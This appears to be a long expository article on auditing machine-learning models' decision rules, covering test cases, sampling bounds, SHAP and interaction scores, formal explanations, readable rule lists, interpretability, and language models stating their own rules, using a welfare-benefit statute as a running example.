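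The study also includes a larger set of 19,663 situations, most of them from existing simulators. In 73% to 85% of the errors that the six most accurate systems made there, the system had read every measured fact correctly. This is weaker evidence that they applied the wrong rule, because the measured facts did not always determine the right action. The answer key was also too strict in places. The researchers calculated the consequences of each action in three simulators and looked at the actions marked wrong although GPT-6.1 had read the facts correctly. They found that 34%, 64% and 96% of these actions, respectively, were as good as the official answer.

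### How many cases are enough?

Gardner and colleagues state that contrast sets can show a model's rule is wrong near a given case but cannot confirm it is right, because nobody can label every possible edit. This limit applies to sentences, but the Dutch tort law rule has only 1,024 possible cases, so an auditor can test the model on all of them and exclude every rival rule. For larger tasks, the auditor needs either a formal proof over all inputs or an estimate of what the tests could have missed.

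Bilodeau and colleagues provide such an estimate for testing whether a model depends on a feature near a given case. Suppose the model outputs zero for the case itself. An auditor wants to know whether the output stays at zero when she raises the feature by up to δ, or reaches at least ε somewhere in that range. She tries *n* random values in the range and concludes that the model depends on the feature if any output is above zero. This test has no false positives, but it can miss a dependence.

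How often it does so depends on how abruptly the output can change. If the output can change by at most *L* per unit of the feature, then around any point where it reaches ε there is a stretch of length 2ε/*L* in which it is above zero. A random value falls into this stretch with probability 2ε/(*L*δ), which gives

```
sensitivity = 1 − ( 1 − 2ε/(Lδ) )ⁿ
```

If each query independently has a 10% chance of exposing the dependence, 22 queries give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. No test based on SHAP or Integrated Gradients is guaranteed to do better than guessing at whether the dependence exists, even with the limit on how fast the output changes.

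The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that the auditor has to vary together. The theorem for several features raises the probability for one feature to the power of the number of features. A 10% chance for one feature becomes 1% for two and 0.1% for three, so the number of queries needed for 90% sensitivity rises from 22 to 230 and then to about 2,300. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a watermark that covers ten pixels, for which roughly 20,000 queries are enough. They also prove that no method of choosing queries that ignores how the model works can do much better in the worst case.

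Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the proof assumes that the whole stretch around the highest output lies inside the range the auditor samples. If the highest output occurs at the end of the range, as it does for a score that only rises, half of the stretch lies outside it. The 10% chance then falls to 5%, and the auditor needs 45 queries instead of 22. In the watermark example, if the output peaks when all ten pixels are at their limits, the number of queries rises from about 20,000 to about 22 million. Testing the limits directly would catch this case with far fewer queries.

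Knowing the intended rule can reduce the number of tests needed much more. Suppose an auditor wants to check whether a model of the welfare benefit uses gender, and the model follows the statute. Changing an applicant's gender affects the decision only if the applicant is aged 60 to 64 and meets the other five conditions. If the auditor picks applicants at random and switches their gender, she needs about 6,600 of them for a 90% chance of seeing a decision change. If she knows the other five conditions, she can pick applicants who meet them and vary only the age at random, which reduces the number to 46. If she also knows the pensionable ages, one applicant aged 62 is enough.

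Random cases are still useful for estimating how often a model fails. If a model fails on a share *r* of all cases, it gets all 1,000 cases in a random sample right with probability (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *r* is about 0.3%. An auditor who sees no failures in 1,000 random cases can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Lowering this bound to 0.03% takes about 10,000 random cases without a failure.

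The bound applies only to the population from which the cases come. With the value ranges of the welfare experiment, only 0.27% of completely random applicants are eligible. A model that refused everybody would be wrong only about those applicants, so it would have a 7% chance of getting 1,000 random cases right. But it would be wrong about 38% of applicants who meet conditions 2 to 6. A model with swapped pension ages would be wrong about 5% of these applicants, so it would have practically no chance of getting 1,000 of them right.

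### When nobody can state the whole rule

Constructing a boundary pair requires knowing where the threshold is. A radiologist can't say how cloudy a lung must be before a network should detect pneumonia, so she can't construct a pair on either side of that threshold. She can label real images, but then her test covers only the cases she has.

Invariance and directional tests require much less, because neither needs a correct diagnosis or risk for any patient. In an invariance test, a radiologist who knows that the side marker on an X-ray is irrelevant can swap markers and check that the output stays the same, as DeGrave and colleagues did. In a directional test, a doctor who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous can add asthma to a patient's record and check that the predicted risk doesn't fall. The directional test would have exposed the fault in the pneumonia models, which an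 ordinary test would have missed.

These tests are also easier to pass. A model that predicts the same risk for every patient passes all invariance tests and every test that only forbids a change in the wrong direction. The tests can exclude models that break a known part of the rule, but passing them does not show that a model follows the rest of it.

Verifying a model with attributions also requires a stated rule, but attributions can point to a feature nobody had thought to test, such as the source tag in the horse pictures.

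Language models can generate more tests automatically, and *AutoTestForge* mentions several tools that do this. But each test needs a correct answer. Gardner and colleagues point out that automating edits that change the right answer usually requires a model that can already do the task, so they relied on experts. Editing an example took one to three minutes for most of their data sets, so 1,000 examples took about 17 to 50 hours, a modest amount of work for a model that will make decisions about many people.

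### Unrealistic cases

Changing one feature at a time can produce impossible cases. If an auditor changes the patient's gender in a doctor's note, the note may describe a pregnant man. The model may get such a case wrong without affecting any real patient. SHAP has the same problem when it combines features from different cases, but in a direct test a person can inspect each case and discard the impossible ones.

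Edited versions of real cases are less likely to be flawed than cases written from scratch. Gardner and colleagues checked whether their edited examples were simply confusing by answering some that other members of the team had edited. On film reviews, their accuracy was 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions. On a data set about what pronouns and other expressions refer to, their accuracy fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so some of those edits made the task harder. The language model's score on that data set fell further, from 70.5 to 55.4.

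Boundary pairs for the welfare benefit are mostly realistic too. An applicant could easily be 59 or live 50 miles from the hospital, and these are the people for whom a small error in the rule changes the decision. The full sweep also includes applicants aged 0 to 17, who are unrealistic, and an auditor can reasonably ignore errors about them.

Artificial cases can still mislead readers about how a fault behaves in practice. In the study by Li and colleagues, giving JEV its own answers about the facts raised its accuracy by 17.7 points in the artificial situations, but by only 2.1 points in 2,783 situations from the main benchmark. One reason is that the facts in the benchmark often did not determine the right action. The artificial situations revealed a fault in JEV, but they did not show that this fault caused most of its errors elsewhere.

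### Training for the test

A developer who knows the test cases can train a model to pass them. A large network could memorise the answers to only eight boundary pairs without learning any of the conditions. Gardner and colleagues therefore kept their contrast sets out of the training data. Li and colleagues generated new situations for their follow-up experiments because models can overfit to a fixed public benchmark.

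An auditor of the welfare benefit can publish the conditions she will test and still keep the cases unpredictable. A married applicant who is in the country and meets conditions 2 to 6 can have any of 1,818,000 combinations of contributions, resources, patient type and distance. The auditor can draw a new combination for each pair of ages and new random values for the noise features, so memorising old cases would not help the model.

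A developer could respond by training on pairs from the same kind of generator, as Steging and colleagues did to repair their networks. This is largely harmless, because a model that handles new pairs correctly has learned something about the condition. It becomes a problem when the developer and the auditor omit the same cases. If both generate absence pairs only for the spouses of in-patients, the model can pass any number of new tests and still approve payments to absent spouses of out-patients.

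## Reading the rule from the model

A test suite can miss the absent spouses of out-patients because it covers only the cases that somebody chose. An auditor who could read the whole rule from the model would not depend on that choice. A bar chart of attribution scores doesn't show the whole rule, but several other methods extract more of it. The model with swapped pension ages is a convenient test of these methods, because a method that cannot distinguish it from the correct model is unlikely to verify anything subtler.

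### Dependence plots and interaction scores

If the model applies the pension ages correctly, a dependence plot, which sets each case's SHAP value for age against the applicant's age, has its points at these heights:

| Age | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | −0.3875 | −0.3625 |
| 60 to 64 | 0.3625 | −0.1125 |
| 65 or over | 0.6125 | 0.6375 |

The model with swapped ages exchanges the two columns, so without colours the plot looks the same for both models. Colouring the points by gender distinguishes the models, because the points that rise at 60 belong to women in one plot and to men in the other.

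Interaction scores make the difference explicit. With two features, the interaction is the part of the output that remains after subtracting the average output and the effect of each feature alone. The output for a woman of 62 breaks down as follows:

| Part of the output | Correct ages | Swapped ages |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Age alone | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Gender alone | 0.025 | −0.025 |
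| Age and gender together | 0.475 | −0.475 |
| Total | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary SHAP value gives each feature half of the interaction, which is why gender scored 0.025 + 0.2375 = 0.2625 for her under the correct rule. The auditor again needs the sign, because the mean absolute interaction is 0.0475 under both rules.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, used interaction scores on a model that predicts deaths from the health records of 14,407 Americans. Being male always raised the predicted risk, which made it hard to see how the effect changed with age. The interaction scores for age and sex showed that the gap between men and women was widest at age 60. For a kidney disease data set with 333 features, they estimate that methods for arbitrary models would need almost two days of processor time to compute ordinary SHAP values and over three years to compute interaction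 scores. They avoided this with an exact algorithm that works only for models built from decision trees.

Plotting the model's output is often simpler. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) draw one curve per case to show how the output changes as one feature varies. Averaging these curves can hide an interaction such as the one between distance and patient type, but the individual curves step down at 50 miles for in-patients and up for out-patients. For age, every curve would step at 60 for women and 65 for men, or the reverse in the swapped model, so the plot shows the pension ages directly.

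However, only about seven in a thousand random applicants meet conditions 2 to 6, and everyone else's curve is flat at zero. The analyst also has to choose which feature to colour by, and there are 66 possible pairs among the 12 relevant features and 2,016 among all 64 features in the welfare experiment. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that coloured SHAP plots become hard to read when the interactions are complex.

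### Rebuilding the whole function

Scores for pairs are only the beginning. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, define attributions that score every group of up to *n* features. With *n* = 1, these are ordinary Shapley values. With *n* equal to the number of features, they break the model *f* down completely:

```
f(x) = Σ f_S(x_S)
```

The sum runs over all groups S of features, including the empty group, and each component f_S depends only on the features in its group. The pension rule has four components: the average output, a curve for age, one number for each gender, and an interaction curve for each gender. Adding up all four gives the decision for any applicant.

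This requires the complete curves, not just the scores for one case. The four numbers for the woman of 62 show how the model treats a man of her age, but not how it treats a woman of 61. The first two add up to 0.5 under the correct rule, so the model accepts half of all people aged 62, and since it accepts her, it must refuse a man of that age.

If *n* is smaller than the number of features, different models can have the same scores. But the scores recover a model exactly if it has no interactions among more than *n* features and unrevealed features are filled in without regard to the revealed ones. So if a model only adds up effects of single features and pairs, its curves and pair charts show its whole rule.

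The welfare statute is not such a model, because an applicant must meet all six conditions at once, which makes all 12 features interact. Twelve features form 4,096 groups, and the experiment's 64 features form about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Estimating the larger interactions is also difficult. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover checkerboard patterns in several dimensions, using up to a million samples. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely but could only detect that a seven-way interaction existed.

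The full breakdown thus turns a statute of six conditions into thousands of components. The statute is short because it uses words such as "and", "or" and "if", while the breakdown can only add components together. Bordt and von Luxburg found something similar with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case according to the training cases most like it. One sentence describes how the classifier works, but it has interactions among many features.

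### Proofs about a range of cases

Formal explanations are closer to the language of a statute. A set of an applicant's feature values is *sufficient* if the model would make the same decision whatever values the other features had. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any value would make it insufficient. Researchers call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation.

Under the statute, one minimal sufficient set for the woman of 70 is her age, four of her contributions, her marriage, her presence in the country, her £1,000, her husband's in-patient status and the distance of 20 miles. It leaves out her gender, because men of 70 qualify too, and one contribution, because she paid all five and needs only four. Any of the five could be left out, so she has five such sets. An algorithm that checked each contribution separately would find each one dispensable, but if two were removed,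 the remaining facts would no longer guarantee the outcome.

A sufficient set of features does not measure how much each feature influences the decision. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, give the example of a final mark that is the larger of the mark for an optional project and a weighted total of the quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%). A student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in homework and 8 in the project gets a B, which requires at least 7 and less than 9. The quiz and project marks are sufficient for that grade without the exam, even though the exam has the largest weight in the total. The project guarantees at least 8, and with 5 in the quiz, perfect marks in the exam and homework would bring the total only to 8.5.

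The minimal sufficient sets for the woman of 70 are the same under the correct and swapped pension ages, because everyone of that age meets the age condition under both rules. Izza and colleagues propose a more informative version that widens each value to the largest range that keeps the guarantee. For a woman of 62 who is otherwise like the woman of 70, the widened explanation under the correct rule is that the model accepts every woman of 60 or over who has paid the same four contributions, is married to the patient, is not absent, has under £3,000 and lives under 50 miles from an in-patient. The swapped model refuses her, and the explanation is that it refuses every woman under 65.

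One proof of the first statement covers 12.3 million applicants, whereas a boundary pair covers two. The choice of applicant still matters, because for the woman of 70, whose minimal sets omit gender, the age range widens to "65 or over" under both rules. Twenty well-chosen statements would cover every eligible applicant and another 17 would cover every refused one, so proving all 37 would verify the model for all 52 billion applicants. An auditor who has the statute could also use a verification program to search for any applicant on whom the model and the statute disagree.

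How much anyone can prove depends on the model. Izza and colleagues compute their explanations for tree ensembles, lists of rules, and monotonic models, in which increasing a given input can only move the output in one direction. Exact methods also exist for networks that compute piecewise-linear functions, but they quickly become impractical as the networks grow. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), a survey, describes the usual compromise of proving the guarantee only for inputs close to the case being explained. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the computation further by starting with a much smaller version of the network and refining it where necessary.

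*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) applied such methods to four networks that recognise handwritten digits or traffic signs. The guarantees hold when each pixel changes by at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs. The average explanation contained between 114 and 333 pixels and took between 9 and 138 seconds to compute. For three of the four networks, it was smaller than the best earlier method's.

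These are proofs, but they cover only tiny changes to one picture. If a similar proof for the 62-year-old woman covered only ages within a year of hers, it would not cover 60 or 65. Exact methods might be able to cover the full range of ages for a network as small as those in the welfare experiment. For an image classifier, the explanation is also still a set of pixels, with the same ambiguity as a heat map.

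### Models that people can read

Rudin argues that developers should avoid the problem by using models that people can read. Her alternative to COMPAS is a list of rules that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. She reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone who reads it can see that it treats young men differently from young women, and object.

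A rule list would reveal the swapped pension ages just as easily. The correct list accepts any woman aged 60 or over, and otherwise accepts anyone aged 65 or over. The swapped list has "man" in place of "woman". An auditor can see the difference without running the model or choosing test cases.

The main objection is that readable models may be less accurate. Rudin replies that the difference is often small when the data consist of meaningful features, such as ages and prior offences. Bordt and von Luxburg's results partly support her. They compared four types of classifier on four data sets, and the readable one, which added up a separate curve for each feature, did fairly well, but on the more complex data a model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. Lundberg and colleagues found that ensembles of trees predicted better than linear models on three medical data sets, but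 linear models are among the least flexible readable models, so we can infer little about the others from this result.

Lundberg and colleagues also argue that simple models can be less interpretable. They simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, and a linear model began to use irrelevant features once the relationship was curved. Like Cickovic and Serafino's simulation, this is a warning against reading the weights as facts about the world. The weights still correctly show that the model uses those features.

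Rules that look clear can still be ambiguous, which is a more serious problem for auditing. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, found contradictory rules and rules with redundant conditions in rule sets produced by widely used software. Suppose a model has three rules: accept women aged 60 or over, accept everyone aged 65 or over, and refuse everyone under 65. The first and third rules conflict for a woman of 62. If acceptance takes priority, the model applies the correct pension ages, but if refusal does, the pensionable age is 65 for everyone. A reader who sees only the rules cannot tell which takes priority.

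Decision trees avoid such conflicts because each case follows exactly one path. Ordered lists avoid them because the first matching rule determines the output, but readers of a long list must remember that each rule applies only when no earlier rule does. Siala and colleagues note that finding a minimal sufficient set for a decision list is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every list. Although a list of three rules is easy to read, one with hundreds may itself need formal analysis.

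Readable rules are hard to write for images and text because of the features. A short rule about individual pixels could hardly recognise pneumonia, and a long one would be unreadable. Rudin points to networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. A doctor could see that such a network matched a patch of lung to a patch from an earlier patient, but not whether it matched them on cloudiness or on some texture left by the X-ray machine.

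### The procedure inside a network

Researchers can also examine the internal computation of a network that nobody designed to be readable. This reveals the network's *procedure*, the steps that produce each decision, rather than its decision rule, which specifies the decision each input receives. Two programs can implement the same rule through different procedures. One might compare a woman's age with 60 and a man's with 65, while the other might add five years to every woman's age and then compare everyone's age with 65.

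Trained networks differ in this way too. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. The networks represent each number as a point on a circle. Some then add the two angles, like someone moving a clock hand forward. Others take the average of the two points. For points at angles A and B, this average is

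```
cos((A − B)/2) · ( cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2) )
```

The bracket on the right points along half the total angle, and the network can compute the answer from that direction. The factor in front is close to zero when the two points are almost opposite each other, which makes the result too small to be of much use. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Small changes to a network's design or starting weights could change which procedure it learned from the same data, and some networks used several procedures in parallel.

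There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums, so one could verify a network's rule by running them all, without knowing which procedure the network uses.

The difference between the programs matters to someone who wants to change the model. Suppose a new law raises the pensionable age for men to 67. In the first pension program, replacing 65 with 67 works as intended. In the second, the same edit also raises the pensionable age for women from 60 to 62. No test of the original programs would have predicted this, because they made identical decisions.

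Knowing the procedure also matters when there are too many inputs to test. If an analyst could show that a network adds five years to a woman's age, compares the result with 65 and does nothing else that affects the decision, the analyst would know its decision at every age. The analysis would also distinguish a network with the correct pension ages from one with the ages swapped, which would add the five years for men. The hard part is showing that nothing else affects the decision, because an analyst who had found one of several parallel procedures might mistake it for the whole computation.

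One common technique is activation patching, which Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) use in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. The researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. If the inputs are a woman and a man, both aged 62, a changed decision would show that the copied value carries information about gender, but not how the network uses that information at other ages. Patching requires access to the network's internals and considerable expertise, whereas running the model on the two applicants takes two queries.

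Different analysts may also arrive at different procedures for the same network. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, listed every candidate explanation for small networks that compute simple logical functions. Several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and one part could have several interpretations. The competing explanations agree on the outputs the researchers checked, so this ambiguity does not undermine what those outputs establish about the rule. But the explanations may disagree on other inputs, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the procedure to predict decisions on them.

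### Asking the model

Researchers can also ask a language model to describe its rule in words. Such descriptions are often plausible but wrong about what determined the output, so Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to give more accurate ones. They analysed a model with existing methods, then trained a copy of it, or a different model, to predict the results of that analysis.

The training worked reasonably well for describing the meaning of internal features, which are directions in a model's internal state that respond to certain inputs. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model described its own features, the descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the reference labels, compared with 59 for copying the label of the most similar feature in the training data. A related model almost nine times as large scored at most 74. The smaller model's advantage was much greater on whole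 internal states, a type of input that was absent from the training.

Li, Guo and colleagues also trained models to describe what they call decision rules, meaning which words of the input affect the answer. For example, a model learns to predict whether its answer to a question would change if someone removed a hint. Like an accurate attribution, a perfect prediction would show only whether the model relies on part of the input, so it would not distinguish the two pension models. Anyone who can run the model can also remove the hint and check whether the answer changes.

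*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, by Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), is about whole rules. It uses 480 puzzles, each showing a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked three models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, for both the finished grid and the rule.

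When the models received the grids as text and could use programming tools, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one. The figure was about 27% for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is less certain, because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids.

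In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle. Claude's stated rule was to find the least common colours, sort them by their code numbers and return the second, or the only one if there was just one. This rule fits the examples and produces the right grid, but it relies on code numbers that are arbitrary labels. That fault is visible in the stated rule but not in the grid. Knowing the stated rule, one could test for the fault by changing the code numbers, which should not affect which square is in the middle.

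It is less clear how far these statements reflect what the models did. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that the model used the rule it stated, because many rules produce the same grid. When the models received the puzzles as images, they often stated the intended rule but failed to apply it. 40.0% of o3's rules were as intended, but only 29.2% of its grids were correct. The stated rules also varied between attempts. Each model attempted 48 puzzles three times as text, without tools, and the researchers put all three rules in the same category in only a little over half of the cases they could compare.

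A language model that decides welfare claims might therefore answer that the pensionable age is 60 for women and 65 for men because the statute was in its training data, even if it decides claims differently. After this answer, an auditor still has to test the model on the two 62-year-old applicants. If the model reverses the ages, the auditor has a specific fault to look for after asking only one question.
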